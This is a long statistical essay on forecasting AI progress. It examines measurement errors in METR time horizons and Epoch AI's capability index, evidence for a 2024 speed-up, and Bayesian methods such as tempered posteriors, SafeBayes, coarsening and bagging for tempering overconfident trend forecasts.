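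The same problem affected shorter horizons in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons that year were between 1 and 4 hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of attempts at tasks of 1 to 2 hours but none at tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The post also argues that the logistic shape makes an exponential trend almost inevitable. A METR employee replied that other curves give an exponential trend too, because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Even if that is right, the estimates of individual horizons are no more precise.

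Errors in the newest horizons affect a forecast more than errors in older ones. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to the log horizons of 15 systems released two months apart, and extends it 14 months beyond the last one. If the last three horizons are each one doubling too high, the forecast is 1.1 doublings too high, and the fitted doubling time is 3.5 months when the true one is 4. The same error in the middle three would raise the forecast by only 0.2 doublings. Averaging over more new systems doesn't remove the error, because they are all tested on the same few long tasks, and overestimating the length of one task can raise all their horizons together.

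A forecaster can give less weight to horizons with wide intervals. But METR's intervals come from redrawing the tasks and attempts at random, so they don't account for bias from the shape of the curve or from errors in task lengths.

Longer tasks would help, and METR's November 2026 update added some, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian caution that although difficulty has risen with the logarithm of length on current tasks, it may not do so on longer ones. Open-ended tasks may also measure something different. In one of them, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR researchers, who considered none of the designs useful.

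### How re-estimation moves ECI scores

Epoch AI estimates ECI scores together with the difficulty of the benchmarks, so a system's score can change without anyone testing it again. Adding a benchmark changes the estimated capability of the systems tested on it. This changes the estimated difficulty of the other benchmarks those systems were tested on, and therefore the scores of other systems.

Corrections to old benchmarks have similar effects. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers, so it now divides scores on that version by the highest attainable score, 57%. This raises a score of 10% to 18% and a score of 50% to 88%. If a system has also been tested on the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only the new result.

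The ECI scale is fixed at two systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and this can also change the apparent pace of progress. Suppose new results widen the underlying gap between these two systems by 10% but leave GPT-5's distance from stronger systems unchanged. The gap is still set to 20 points, so a system that was 20 points above GPT-5 is now 18.2 points above it. Epoch AI also includes METR's time horizons among the ECI's benchmarks, so the ECI is not a fully independent check on METR's trend.

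### Errors of level and errors of slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing the doubling time. Averaging human times differently has roughly this effect. Kwa says that METR's choice of the geometric mean gives times about 20% shorter than the arithmetic mean would. Halving or doubling every horizon moves a forecast date by only one doubling time, but a larger error can move it further. Moss's straight line reaches an 80% horizon of one month, on average, in February 2029 by the typical definition and in October 2030 by the marginal one.

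An error changes the slope of the measured trend if it grows or shrinks as systems improve. METR's regularisation mistake did this, because it raised the 50% horizons of strong systems while generally lowering those of weak ones, which made progress look too fast. Noise in task lengths probably does the same, since METR found that it had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. If the noise correction for Opus 4.6 is right, the doubling time over the nearly ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6 was about 5 months instead of 3.8. Over the seven years from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the same correction changes the doubling time only from 5.8 months to 6.1.

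Changing the task suite affected the slope too. The January 2026 suite raised the horizons of recent systems but lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same systems. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Some possible slope errors are harder to test. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have assigned more skilled people to harder tasks. The human completion times for harder tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

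Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suspects an error in the opposite direction, arguing that the gap between benchmark performance and real research work is widening. His evidence includes OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data cover only four months at one company, and the tasks that staff give to AI systems may change as the systems improve. But if Naam is right, a better statistical model of METR's tests would not correct the slope, because the error lies in the choice of tasks.

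## Changes of pace and the choice of which years to fit

A wrong assumption about scatter mostly affects how sure a forecaster is. A change of pace is more damaging, because it puts the forecast itself off course and the error grows with every further month of extrapolation. As in the earlier seven-year example, waiting for more data corrects it only slowly. If the pace changes once and systems arrive evenly, the weight of the new pace in the slope of the least-squares line is

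$$q^2(3-2q),$$

where $q$ is the share of the record that lies after the change. A new pace that covers a tenth of the record gets 3% of the weight, and one that covers a fifth gets 10%. It gets half only when it has lasted as long as the old pace did. The old systems may be accurate measurements, but of a pace that no longer holds, and a straight-line model has no way to let them expire.

Excluding the old years removes this error but leaves fewer systems to fit. For METR's time horizons, the choice of starting year makes a very large difference.

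### Evidence that progress sped up in 2024

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR calculated them:

| Systems included | Older task suite | Newer task suite | Growth per year, newer suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

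METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the newer suite, so the full record still uses the old estimates for those models. The table also predates the March 2026 correction that lowered the horizons of strong systems, so the most recent doubling times are probably a little too short.

Part of the speed-up may come from the scale, because Fithian found an unusually easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The leading systems crossed most of that range in 2024, from about 7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April to 39 for o1 in December, so a modest gain in ability could have looked like very fast growth. The easy stretch can't explain the growth in 2025, which all took place above 30 minutes. On the older suite, the horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 289 for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 119 days.

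Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. One of the eight used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and the other for the rest.

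To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later systems, then added one observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, it chose errors over the following six months as its main measure. To check robustness, it selected the data in four ways, including only record-setting systems, numbered releases from three large developers, and daily values, which keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. It also dropped single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to see whether the curves' ranking changed.

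The two unconnected lines did best across the ECI, the horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as before. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML a single straight line did best, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

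The agreement among the three series is weaker evidence than it appears because the series overlap. METR's horizons are one of the ECI's inputs, and FrontierMath enters both the ECI and the mathematics index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI and in time horizons may be a shared artefact of measurement. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating series consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since few forecasters in mid-2024 would have thought to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

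Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, based on 13 and 10 record-setting systems respectively. Extending the line for reasoning models gives a record of 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. On this evidence, progress probably sped up in 2024, at least on work that a computer can check, but the size and date of the speed-up are much less certain.

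### Discounting a break found by searching

A forecaster who tries every possible date for a break will find one that improves the fit, even in a record with no break. For *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for a kink between two joined lines fitted to 17 record-setting ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the kink at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

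With the kink at that date, the scores are about 100 times as probable under the kinked line as under a single line. But the kinked line has two extra parameters, a second slope and the date of the kink. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common approximation to the marginal likelihood, penalises each extra parameter by dividing this ratio by $\sqrt{17}$, or by 17 in all, which leaves a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a break.

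The BIC is doubtful here because its derivation assumes that the data can determine every parameter, and a break date has no meaning if no break happened. Another way to discount the result is to estimate how often a search would improve the fit this much by luck. Suppose the pace never changed, the errors are independent and the systems are released at even intervals. A kink at one date fixed in advance would then produce such an improvement in about 0.7% of records, and the best kink in the range that Epoch AI searched would do so in about 4%. If neighbouring releases share errors, and this makes the estimated change in slope 1.5 times as variable as the model assumes, the 4% rises to roughly 25%.

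The probability of a break also depends on the prior. In the discussion under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one commenter proposed starting from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line. Updating those odds with Epoch AI's Bayes factor gives 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break, a probability of 59%. Someone who already expected reasoning training to speed up progress would start with higher odds of a break and end up nearly certain of one.

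The date of the break is harder to establish than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The analysis of METR's record repeatedly removed a random fifth of the systems, and the middle 90% of the resulting break dates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. Both ranges end before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, which seems to rule out those models as the cause.

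This is probably because the fitted curve consists of two joined lines, which can't show a sudden jump. In Epoch AI's later fit, the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the other line in September 2024 and climbs 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A model that has to connect them will therefore place the kink well before the event that caused the jump, so the cause of the speed-up may not be among the events of early 2024.

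### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% horizon at the time was just under five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median for the longest horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile, around 40 hours, was for the horizon "in reality", because she expected METR to have trouble measuring anything that long.

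Opus 4.6 appeared in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her forecast to over 100. Her explanation, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), works out what the rival trends would have implied from a horizon of 5 hours at the start of January:

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
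| Her rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She had started from 20 hours and added a little in case the faster pace was real. In hindsight, she thinks she should have used the previous year's pace instead of the previous seven years'. She also notes she should have counted from Opus 4.5's release in November. That change alone raises the 16 hours to 19 and the 43 to 53.

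A Bayesian mixture would not have done much better. If the 212-day and 118-day trends each get a probability of one half, and either can miss by a typical factor of 1.6 (0.7 doublings), the mixture has a median of 27 hours, a 20th percentile of 14 hours and an 80th percentile of 49 hours. Cotra's numbers are close to these, and a weight of 58% on the slower, 212-day trend reproduces her median exactly.

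Her median was low partly because of the weights. Putting 80% on the faster trend would have raised it to 37 hours. But no choice of weights could have made a horizon above 100 hours likely. Its probability is 2% under the equal mixture and only 4% under the faster trend alone. If her revised forecast is right, the larger error was that her list lacked a faster trend. METR published one two weeks after her forecast, with the 89-day doubling time. The same calculation with that figure gives 87 hours.

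By the time Opus 4.6 was released, the slow trend on the list implied a horizon of 6.4 hours and the fast one 7.7. Its result of 12 hours was surprising under both, and favours the fast trend by only about 1.6 to 1. It did raise the starting level. From 12 hours in February, the slow trend reaches 35 hours by the end of the year and the fast one 83. The updated mixture has a median of about 61 hours, with a 22% chance of more than 100. Cotra's revised figure requires something close to the 2025 pace, which gives 102 hours.

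She also had an argument for faster growth that didn't come from the chart. A month-long project is much easier to divide among several workers than an hour-long one, so the time one person needs may overstate how hard long projects are. An AI system that can manage 80-hour tasks might then manage far longer ones, and its measured horizon would grow superexponentially.

Her revision may still have been too large. Opus 4.6's true horizon was probably nearer 8 hours, judging by the corrections to METR's success curve, and starting from 8 hours lowers all of these projections by a third. METR's existing tasks may not resolve the question, since both figures are far above the tasks' 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

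In her January forecast for the ECI, Cotra extended only the recent pace, 15.5 points a year from a top score of 154, and arrived at 169. The record reached 174 in November, so she was too low by about four months of progress. Using only recent data brought her fairly close, though Epoch AI has since changed how it estimates the index.

### What it costs to give old data less influence

A forecaster can respond to changes of pace in several ways, and each makes the forecast more sensitive to noise. Suppose a new leading system arrives every two months, 24 in all, and single horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Twelve months before the latest system, the pace rose from 2 doublings a year to 3. The forecaster wants the level of the trend a year ahead. All errors below are in doublings:

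| Method | Too low on average by | Typical error from scatter | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all 24 systems | 1.33 | 0.28 | 1.36 |
| Line through the last 12 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Line through the last 6 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| All 24, halving the weight for every 4 months of age | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| All 24, shifted to pass through the latest system | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
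| Two joined lines, with the date of the change known | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If the pace never changed, the scatter column also gives the total error. In that case, fitting only the last six systems as a precaution against a change of pace makes errors nearly four times as large.

**Shorter windows.** Halving the number of systems makes the slope about 2.8 times as uncertain, because the line is fitted to fewer points over a shorter period. The best window therefore usually includes some systems from before the change. Here, the last 12 systems give a better forecast than the last 6, although half of the 12 come from before the change or fall exactly on it. The window is hard to choose because the forecaster doesn't know when the pace changed. Trying several windows and keeping the one with the most striking result is again searching for a break.

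**Discounting.** Giving older systems steadily less weight avoids a sharp cutoff. In a Bayesian model, the forecaster can do this by raising each system's likelihood to a power that falls with its age. In the example, discounting works nearly as well as knowing the date of the change. But with a fixed discount rate, the forecaster never becomes more certain than the last few systems allow, even after years of steady progress. If the weights halve every four months, the forecast rests on the equivalent of about six equally weighted systems.

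**Change-point models.** A Bayesian change-point model treats the number of breaks, their dates and the pace in each period as unknown. It gives each possible history a probability and averages their forecasts using those probabilities as weights, so it depends less on one chosen date than a search for the best kink. If the record shows no sign of a break, most of the weight can go to a single line, so the model loses little accuracy when the pace is steady. But uncertainty about the break date usually makes its forecast worse than the one in the last row of the table.

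The model can also allow for changes that haven't happened yet, which a line through recent data cannot. Suppose the pace changes once every three years on average, by one doubling a year in either direction. If changes arrive at rate $r$ and have size $d$, they add a variance of

$$\frac{r\,d^2H^3}{3}$$

to a forecast $H$ years ahead. With these numbers, the added standard deviation is 0.33 doublings after one year and 1.7 after three, which is a factor of more than three in either direction. The data on AI progress contain one or two possible breaks, so a forecaster has to take $r$ and $d$ almost entirely from the prior. Even so, leaving future breaks out amounts to setting $r$ to zero, which is hard to defend after 2024.

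**Intercept corrections.** Economic forecasters have long adjusted their models by adding the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) recall in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* that people in the 1960s mocked these as "con adjustments". In 1994 David Hendry and Michael Clements published a theory of why the adjustments help. If the level of a series has shifted, a model that keeps forecasting from the old level makes the same error every time. Adding that error back removes it, even if the cause of the shift is unknown.

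Carrying the intercept correction forward fixes the trend's level but not its slope. In the example, it lowers the average shortfall only from 1.33 doublings to 0.82, because the trend still rises too slowly from its new starting point. It also adds the latest system's entire measurement error to the forecast. Restarting the trends from Opus 4.6's 12 hours was an intercept correction, so the doubt about those 12 hours passed directly into the result.

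Castle and colleagues therefore use the correction as a test. After one large error, they adjust the intercept. If the next error is also large and has the same sign, they check whether a new trend explains both. For UK consumer prices after 2021, they estimated the slope of a new trend from a single month's error and used it to forecast prices from April 2022. The typical error was 0.47% over the following 17 months, until the pace changed again. They made these forecasts retrospectively, although each used only data from before its starting date.

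AI forecasters can't expect to detect breaks that quickly. In simulations by Castle and colleagues, one observation was enough to detect a change more than 90% of the time when the change in growth per period was at least four times the scatter, and two were enough when it was twice the scatter. In the example above, the pace rises by a sixth of a doubling per system and the scatter is half a doubling, so the ratio is only a third. The gap between the old trend and the new one takes a year to reach twice the scatter. Castle and colleagues also found that fitting a new trend when no break had happened made forecasts somewhat less accurate, and that some of the lost accuracy had not been recovered after four observations.

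### Whether the pace changed again in 2026

METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Public releases alone are also consistent with Claude Mythos Preview being a single step up, with no change in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says this was a valid reading of the public data, but he thinks the unreleased models that METR examined rule it out. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had warned that a recent jump on agentic tasks, which a system carries out over many steps, was a single data point. He thought an unusually large increase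 in training compute might have caused the jump, and that developers might not be able to sustain such increases.

The fast pace since 2024 could also end. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the total.

A step and a faster pace call for different corrections. After a step, the forecaster should correct the intercept and keep the old slope, so an ECI record of 174 in November 2026 leads to a forecast of about 188 a year later. If the whole frontier now moves 1.9 times as fast, the forecast is about 201. After six months the two forecasts would be about 6 points apart, which is less than the width of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a single new record, about 10 points.

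## Weakening the Bayesian update

Discounting data on old systems protects a forecast against changes in the pace of progress. Reducing the influence of all the data, including data on new systems, counters overconfidence. The forecaster still applies Bayes' rule, but each observation moves beliefs less. A justification of Bayes' rule that doesn't assume one of the models is true helps explain why this is legitimate.

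### Bayes' rule without a true model

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, treat the choice of a posterior as a decision. Of all possible distributions of belief $q$ over the parameters, the forecaster picks the one that minimises

$$E_q[-\log p(y;\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first term is the average loss in log score on the record for parameters drawn from $q$. It is smallest when all belief sits on the best-fitting value. The second term is the divergence of the new beliefs from the prior $\pi$, and it is smallest when beliefs don't change at all. The ordinary posterior is the best compromise. To see this, substitute Bayes' rule into the sum, which then equals

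$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid y)\big)-\log p(y).$$

The marginal likelihood $p(y)$ doesn't depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ is the posterior.

Suppose two growth curves have equal prior probabilities and one leads the other by 6 in log score. With loss measured relative to the leader's, staying at even odds gives an expected loss of 3 and a distance of 0 from the prior. Moving all belief to the leader reduces the expected loss to 0 but increases the distance to 0.693. The sum of the two is smallest, at 0.691, when the leader has a probability of 99.75%, which is what Bayes' rule gives.

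Nothing in the sum refers to the process that produced the data. The prior expresses beliefs about which parameter value fits that process most closely, and a forecaster can hold such beliefs while knowing that every candidate is false. This partly resolves the tension that economists see in giving prior probabilities to false models. Bissiri and colleagues also show that the distance from the prior has to be a KL divergence if updating on the 2025 systems and then on the 2026 systems is to give the same beliefs as updating on both at once. The economist Arnold Zellner had used a similar expression in 1988, but he derived it from ideas about information in probabilities and likelihoods, while Bissiri and colleagues need only a loss function.

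But this justification is weaker than the textbook one. Jewson points out that the posterior remains valid in this sense only for someone who agrees that the sum is the right way to judge beliefs. Minimising the sum doesn't guarantee that a 95% interval will contain its target 95% of the time.

### The weight on the data

Multiplying the loss in the first term by a constant $w$ doesn't change which parameter value has the lowest average loss, but it does change how far the forecaster should move from the prior. The solution is then the tempered posterior:

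$$\pi_w(\theta\mid y)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)^w}{\int\pi(\theta)\,p(y;\theta)^w\,d\theta}.$$

Statisticians often call the weight $w$ the learning rate. Setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Probability theory requires a weight of 1 only when the model is true, though Bissiri and colleagues still treat 1 as the natural value for a false model when the loss is the log score.

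For the two curves that differ by 6, the weight makes a large difference:

| Weight on the data | Odds for the leading curve | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1/2 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1/4 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

The 6 stands in for a difference in log marginal likelihood, since real growth curves have unknown parameters. Grünwald and van Ommen warn that tempering the likelihood at each parameter value and then averaging is not the same as tempering the marginal likelihood. Suppose the leading curve's log likelihood is higher by 8 at its best setting, but the curve loses 2 for having an extra parameter. Tempering at each parameter value with half weight cuts the advantage in fit to 4 but the penalty only to about 1.65, so the odds are 10 to 1 instead of the 20 to 1 that tempering the marginal likelihood gives. At quarter weight they are 2 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1. Tempering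 at each parameter value therefore favours simpler curves.

Within a single curve, a weight of $w$ acts roughly like reducing the sample size from $n$ to $wn$, so intervals widen by a factor of $1/\sqrt w$. If 27 releases share errors and carry as much information as 3 independent ones, a weight of 1/9 makes the interval for their average three times as wide, which is about right.

A drawback of weakening the update is that the prior matters more. Suppose one forecaster starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the leading curve and another with 4 to 1 against it. If the curve has a lead of 6, both forecasters end up giving it at least 99% at full weight. At quarter weight, the first gives it 95% and the second 53%.

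### Choosing the weight by prediction

A forecaster might try to learn the weight by comparing how well the predictive distribution forecasts under different weights. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this tends to select a weight close to 1 on their regression problem, where half the points lie exactly on the true curve and the standard posterior drifts towards needlessly complex models. The mixture of bad curves gets good log scores, so the comparison gives no reason to lower the weight. SafeBayes scores the curves separately instead:

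1. List some candidate weights. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each weight, go through the record in order, and before each observation compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the loss in log score that each parameter value incurs on the new observation, and average these losses over the tempered posterior.
4. Add up the averages over the whole record and choose the weight with the smallest total. If several weights tie, take the largest.

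SafeBayes differs from ordinary scoring only in the third step, where the forecaster takes the logarithm before averaging instead of after. The two totals are close if the posterior is concentrated on models that make similar predictions. If the posterior is spread over models that disagree, the SafeBayes total is higher, and a smaller weight may reduce it by keeping the posterior closer to a prior that favours small coefficients.

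On 100 points from the polynomial version of the problem, SafeBayes selected a weight of about 0.4, and the resulting curve predicted new points very well. In the main experiments, only 4 of the available inputs affected the outcome. Raising the number of inputs from 50 to 100 made standard Bayes worse but hardly affected SafeBayes. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as with a correct model, which is reasonable because half of them carried almost no information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes. These results are good, but Grünwald and van Ommen describe their own test problem as "evilly chosen".

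Grünwald had earlier proved that SafeBayes finds the closest-fitting model when the ratio between any two candidates' densities has an upper limit, a condition that curves with normally distributed scatter don't meet. The proof also requires averaging the posteriors from every stage of the record. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that neither requirement is necessary.

SafeBayes also doesn't address every kind of overconfidence. In the earlier fair-coin example, the two candidate models give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and each has an expected loss of 0.714 per toss. SafeBayes averages the models' losses, so every division of belief between them has the same expected loss, and the weight it selects depends on chance. An equal mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.693, so scoring the mixture's own predictions would favour a low weight, which SafeBayes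 doesn't systematically do.

### Choosing the weight by a tolerance for error

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from what the forecaster believes about the model's errors. They imagine an ideal record that does follow the model, and treat the observed record as a slightly corrupted copy of it. Bayes' rule normally conditions on the two being identical. The coarsened posterior conditions only on their being close in KL divergence. Since nobody knows exactly how close, Miller and Dunson give the permitted distance an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The result is approximately a tempered posterior with weight

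$$w=\frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}.$$

The effective sample size $wn$ is close to $n$ when the record is small and never exceeds $\alpha$ as the record grows. The coarsened posterior therefore never becomes completely certain, whereas a fixed weight only delays certainty.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this by testing whether a coin is fair, with a tolerance of about 2 percentage points, which corresponds to $\alpha=1{,}250$. If recording errors make the coin appear to land heads 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects a fair coin, but the coarsened posterior still assigns it a high probability. If heads come up 56% of the time, both posteriors reject a fair coin, given enough tosses.

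An $\alpha$ of 1,250 would barely affect a forecast from 27 AI systems, because the weight would be 0.98. Trend models probably need a much larger tolerance. For normal scatter, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations corresponds to $\alpha=2/\delta^2$, so a forecaster who expects the model's errors to shift results by about half a standard deviation would choose $\alpha=8$. The 27 systems then get a weight of 0.23 and count as about 6. If one curve's total log score is 6 higher than another's, the odds in its favour are 3.9 to 1. If its lead keeps growing at the same average rate per system, the odds never exceed 5.9 to 1.

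The forecaster has to recompute this posterior from the original prior whenever new systems arrive, because updating in three batches of nine, with the weight calculated separately for each batch, would make the 27 systems count as 12.7 instead of 6.2. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the coarsened posterior can be wider than necessary if the model is better than expected.

### Choosing the weight by coverage

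A third approach is to choose the weight that gives credible intervals the right coverage. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin proposed doing this by resampling. The forecaster draws many artificial records from the real one with replacement, computes a tempered 95% interval from each, and counts how many of the intervals contain the estimate from the real record. If fewer than 95% do, the weight is too high, so the forecaster lowers it and repeats the process.

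In the earlier example of a model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 2, the right weight is known to be 1/4. This weight doubles the width of the interval for the mean and restores 95% coverage.

Wu and Martin compared this rule with SafeBayes and two others. One of them, by Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker, sets the weight so that the tempered update yields as much information on the actual data as an ordinary update would if the model were true. The other, by Simon Lyddon and colleagues, matches the spread of the posterior to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Wu and Martin simulated a regression with four coefficients in which the scatter depended on one of the inputs, while the model assumed constant scatter. When the scatter varied only mildly, all four rules gave weights near 1 and reasonable coverage. In the most severe case, they disagreed widely:

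| Rule | Average weight, 100 observations | Coverage | Average weight, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching coverage | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Matching information gain | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Matching reweighted data | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The last rule gave the data more influence than Bayes' rule does and made the intervals much too narrow. The coverage rule did best, as expected on a test of coverage, but Wu and Martin note that nobody has proved it works in general.

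All four rules failed in another experiment, which estimated how much a diagnostic measure must improve before patients feel that a treatment worked. The model had the wrong relationship between the measure and what patients felt. In the worst case, 95% intervals contained the right answer in about 74% of datasets with 100 patients and 23–29% of those with 400. The posterior was centred on the wrong value, so adding patients only narrowed the intervals around it. When Wu and Martin replaced the model with a loss that counted wrongly classified patients, the coverage rule's intervals contained the right answer 96–97% of the time. A forecaster whose growth curve has the wrong shape has a similar problem, and needs to change what the model fits before adjusting the weight.

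### Averaging over resampled records

Bagging reduces overconfidence without requiring the forecaster to choose a weight. The forecaster resamples the original data with replacement to create perhaps 100 artificial records, applies ordinary Bayes' rule to each, and averages the posteriors. Biologists first suggested this in the early 2000s for inferring evolutionary trees.

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proves that bagging greatly reduces false certainty when two wrong models fit equally well. In a large sample, if the resampled records are as long as the original, the bagged probability of either model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one model or the other gets more than 99% in only 2% of datasets. If the resampled records are much shorter than the original, though still long, the bagged probability of each model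 approaches one half.

In the earlier example of 56 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the 0.6 model has an ordinary posterior probability of 99.2%. Its bagged probability is about 87%, mainly because about one in ten of the resampled records contains fewer than 50 heads and therefore favours the 0.4 model. This is still too confident, since a fair coin is equally far from both models, but it leaves far more room for correction than 99.2%.

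Huggins and Miller recommend choosing between models using resampled records of length $N^{0.95}$ by default, or $N^{0.75}$ if the models are badly wrong and data are plentiful. For 27 systems, these lengths are 23 and 12. If one of the candidate models is true, bagging makes the forecaster slightly too cautious.

Bagging also widens intervals for a model's parameters. *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019) shows that in a simple normal model, the bagged variance is the ordinary posterior variance plus the variance of the estimate across resampled datasets. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the true value is 2, the bagged variance with $n$ records is $(1+4)/n$, compared with a correct value of $4/n$. Bagging raises the coverage of the 95% interval from 67% to 97%. If the model is correct, resampling datasets as large as the original makes the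 interval about 40% too wide.

*Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) gives two reasons to accept this caution. One is reproducibility, meaning that two researchers with separate datasets from the same source should usually get overlapping intervals. The other is Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. A forecaster following it averages the posteriors that different possible datasets would produce, and resampling supplies those datasets.

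### What short AI records allow

Wu and Martin's smallest samples had 100 independent observations, while a forecaster of AI progress may have 15 to 30 dependent ones. The dependence is a more serious problem than the small sample, because it can make a rule fail without any visible sign. Suppose 27 releases carry only as much information as 3 independent ones, so the right weight is 1/9. If the forecaster resamples releases one at a time, the artificial records lose the errors that neighbouring releases share. The coverage rule could then return a weight near 1, and bagging would widen intervals by only about 40% when they should be three times as wide. Resampling whole groups of consecutive releases would preserve the shared errors, but these 27 releases don't contain enough separate groups.

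A forecaster can instead set the weight by judgement, based on an assumed correlation or a tolerance for error. If neighbouring releases have a correlation of 0.8, the weight is about 1/9, and a difference of 6 gives odds of 1.9 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the weight is 1/3 and the odds are 7.4 to 1. A tolerance of half the scatter gives odds of 3.9 to 1. All three are far below the ordinary odds of 400 to 1, so the forecaster can conclude that the ordinary odds are far too high without knowing the exact weight.

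The rules also have different aims, so their disagreement is less damaging than it looks. SafeBayes is for finding a single model that predicts well, and matching coverage is for reporting how uncertain a parameter is. Neither is quite what a forecaster needs, which is good probabilities for future capabilities. Wu and Martin leave open whether a suitable weight could give predictions the right coverage.

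Jewson notes that a single weight cannot, in general, correct every parameter. Suppose the scatter is three times as large in the first and last quarters of the record as in the middle half. The correct weight is then 0.63 for the slope but 1 for the trend's level at the middle of the record. Using 0.63 for both makes the interval for the level 26% too wide. That error may be acceptable, and a forecaster who cares mainly about one quantity can choose the weight for that quantity. Other methods adjust the whole covariance to match the sandwich formula, but they have to estimate that covariance from the same short record.

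Tempering can't give any probability to a curve that is missing from the list, because a prior of zero stays at zero under any weight. In the seven-year example, the closest straight line has a doubling time of 6.1 months, while the current doubling time is 4 months. With 20 systems and a weight of 1/9, the 95% interval widens to roughly 5.0 to 7.9 months, which still excludes the current pace. To include 4 months, the forecaster would have to lower the weight to about 1/48, so that all 20 systems together counted for less than half of one system. The interval would then also extend to nearly 13 months, because a lower weight widens it around the same centre.

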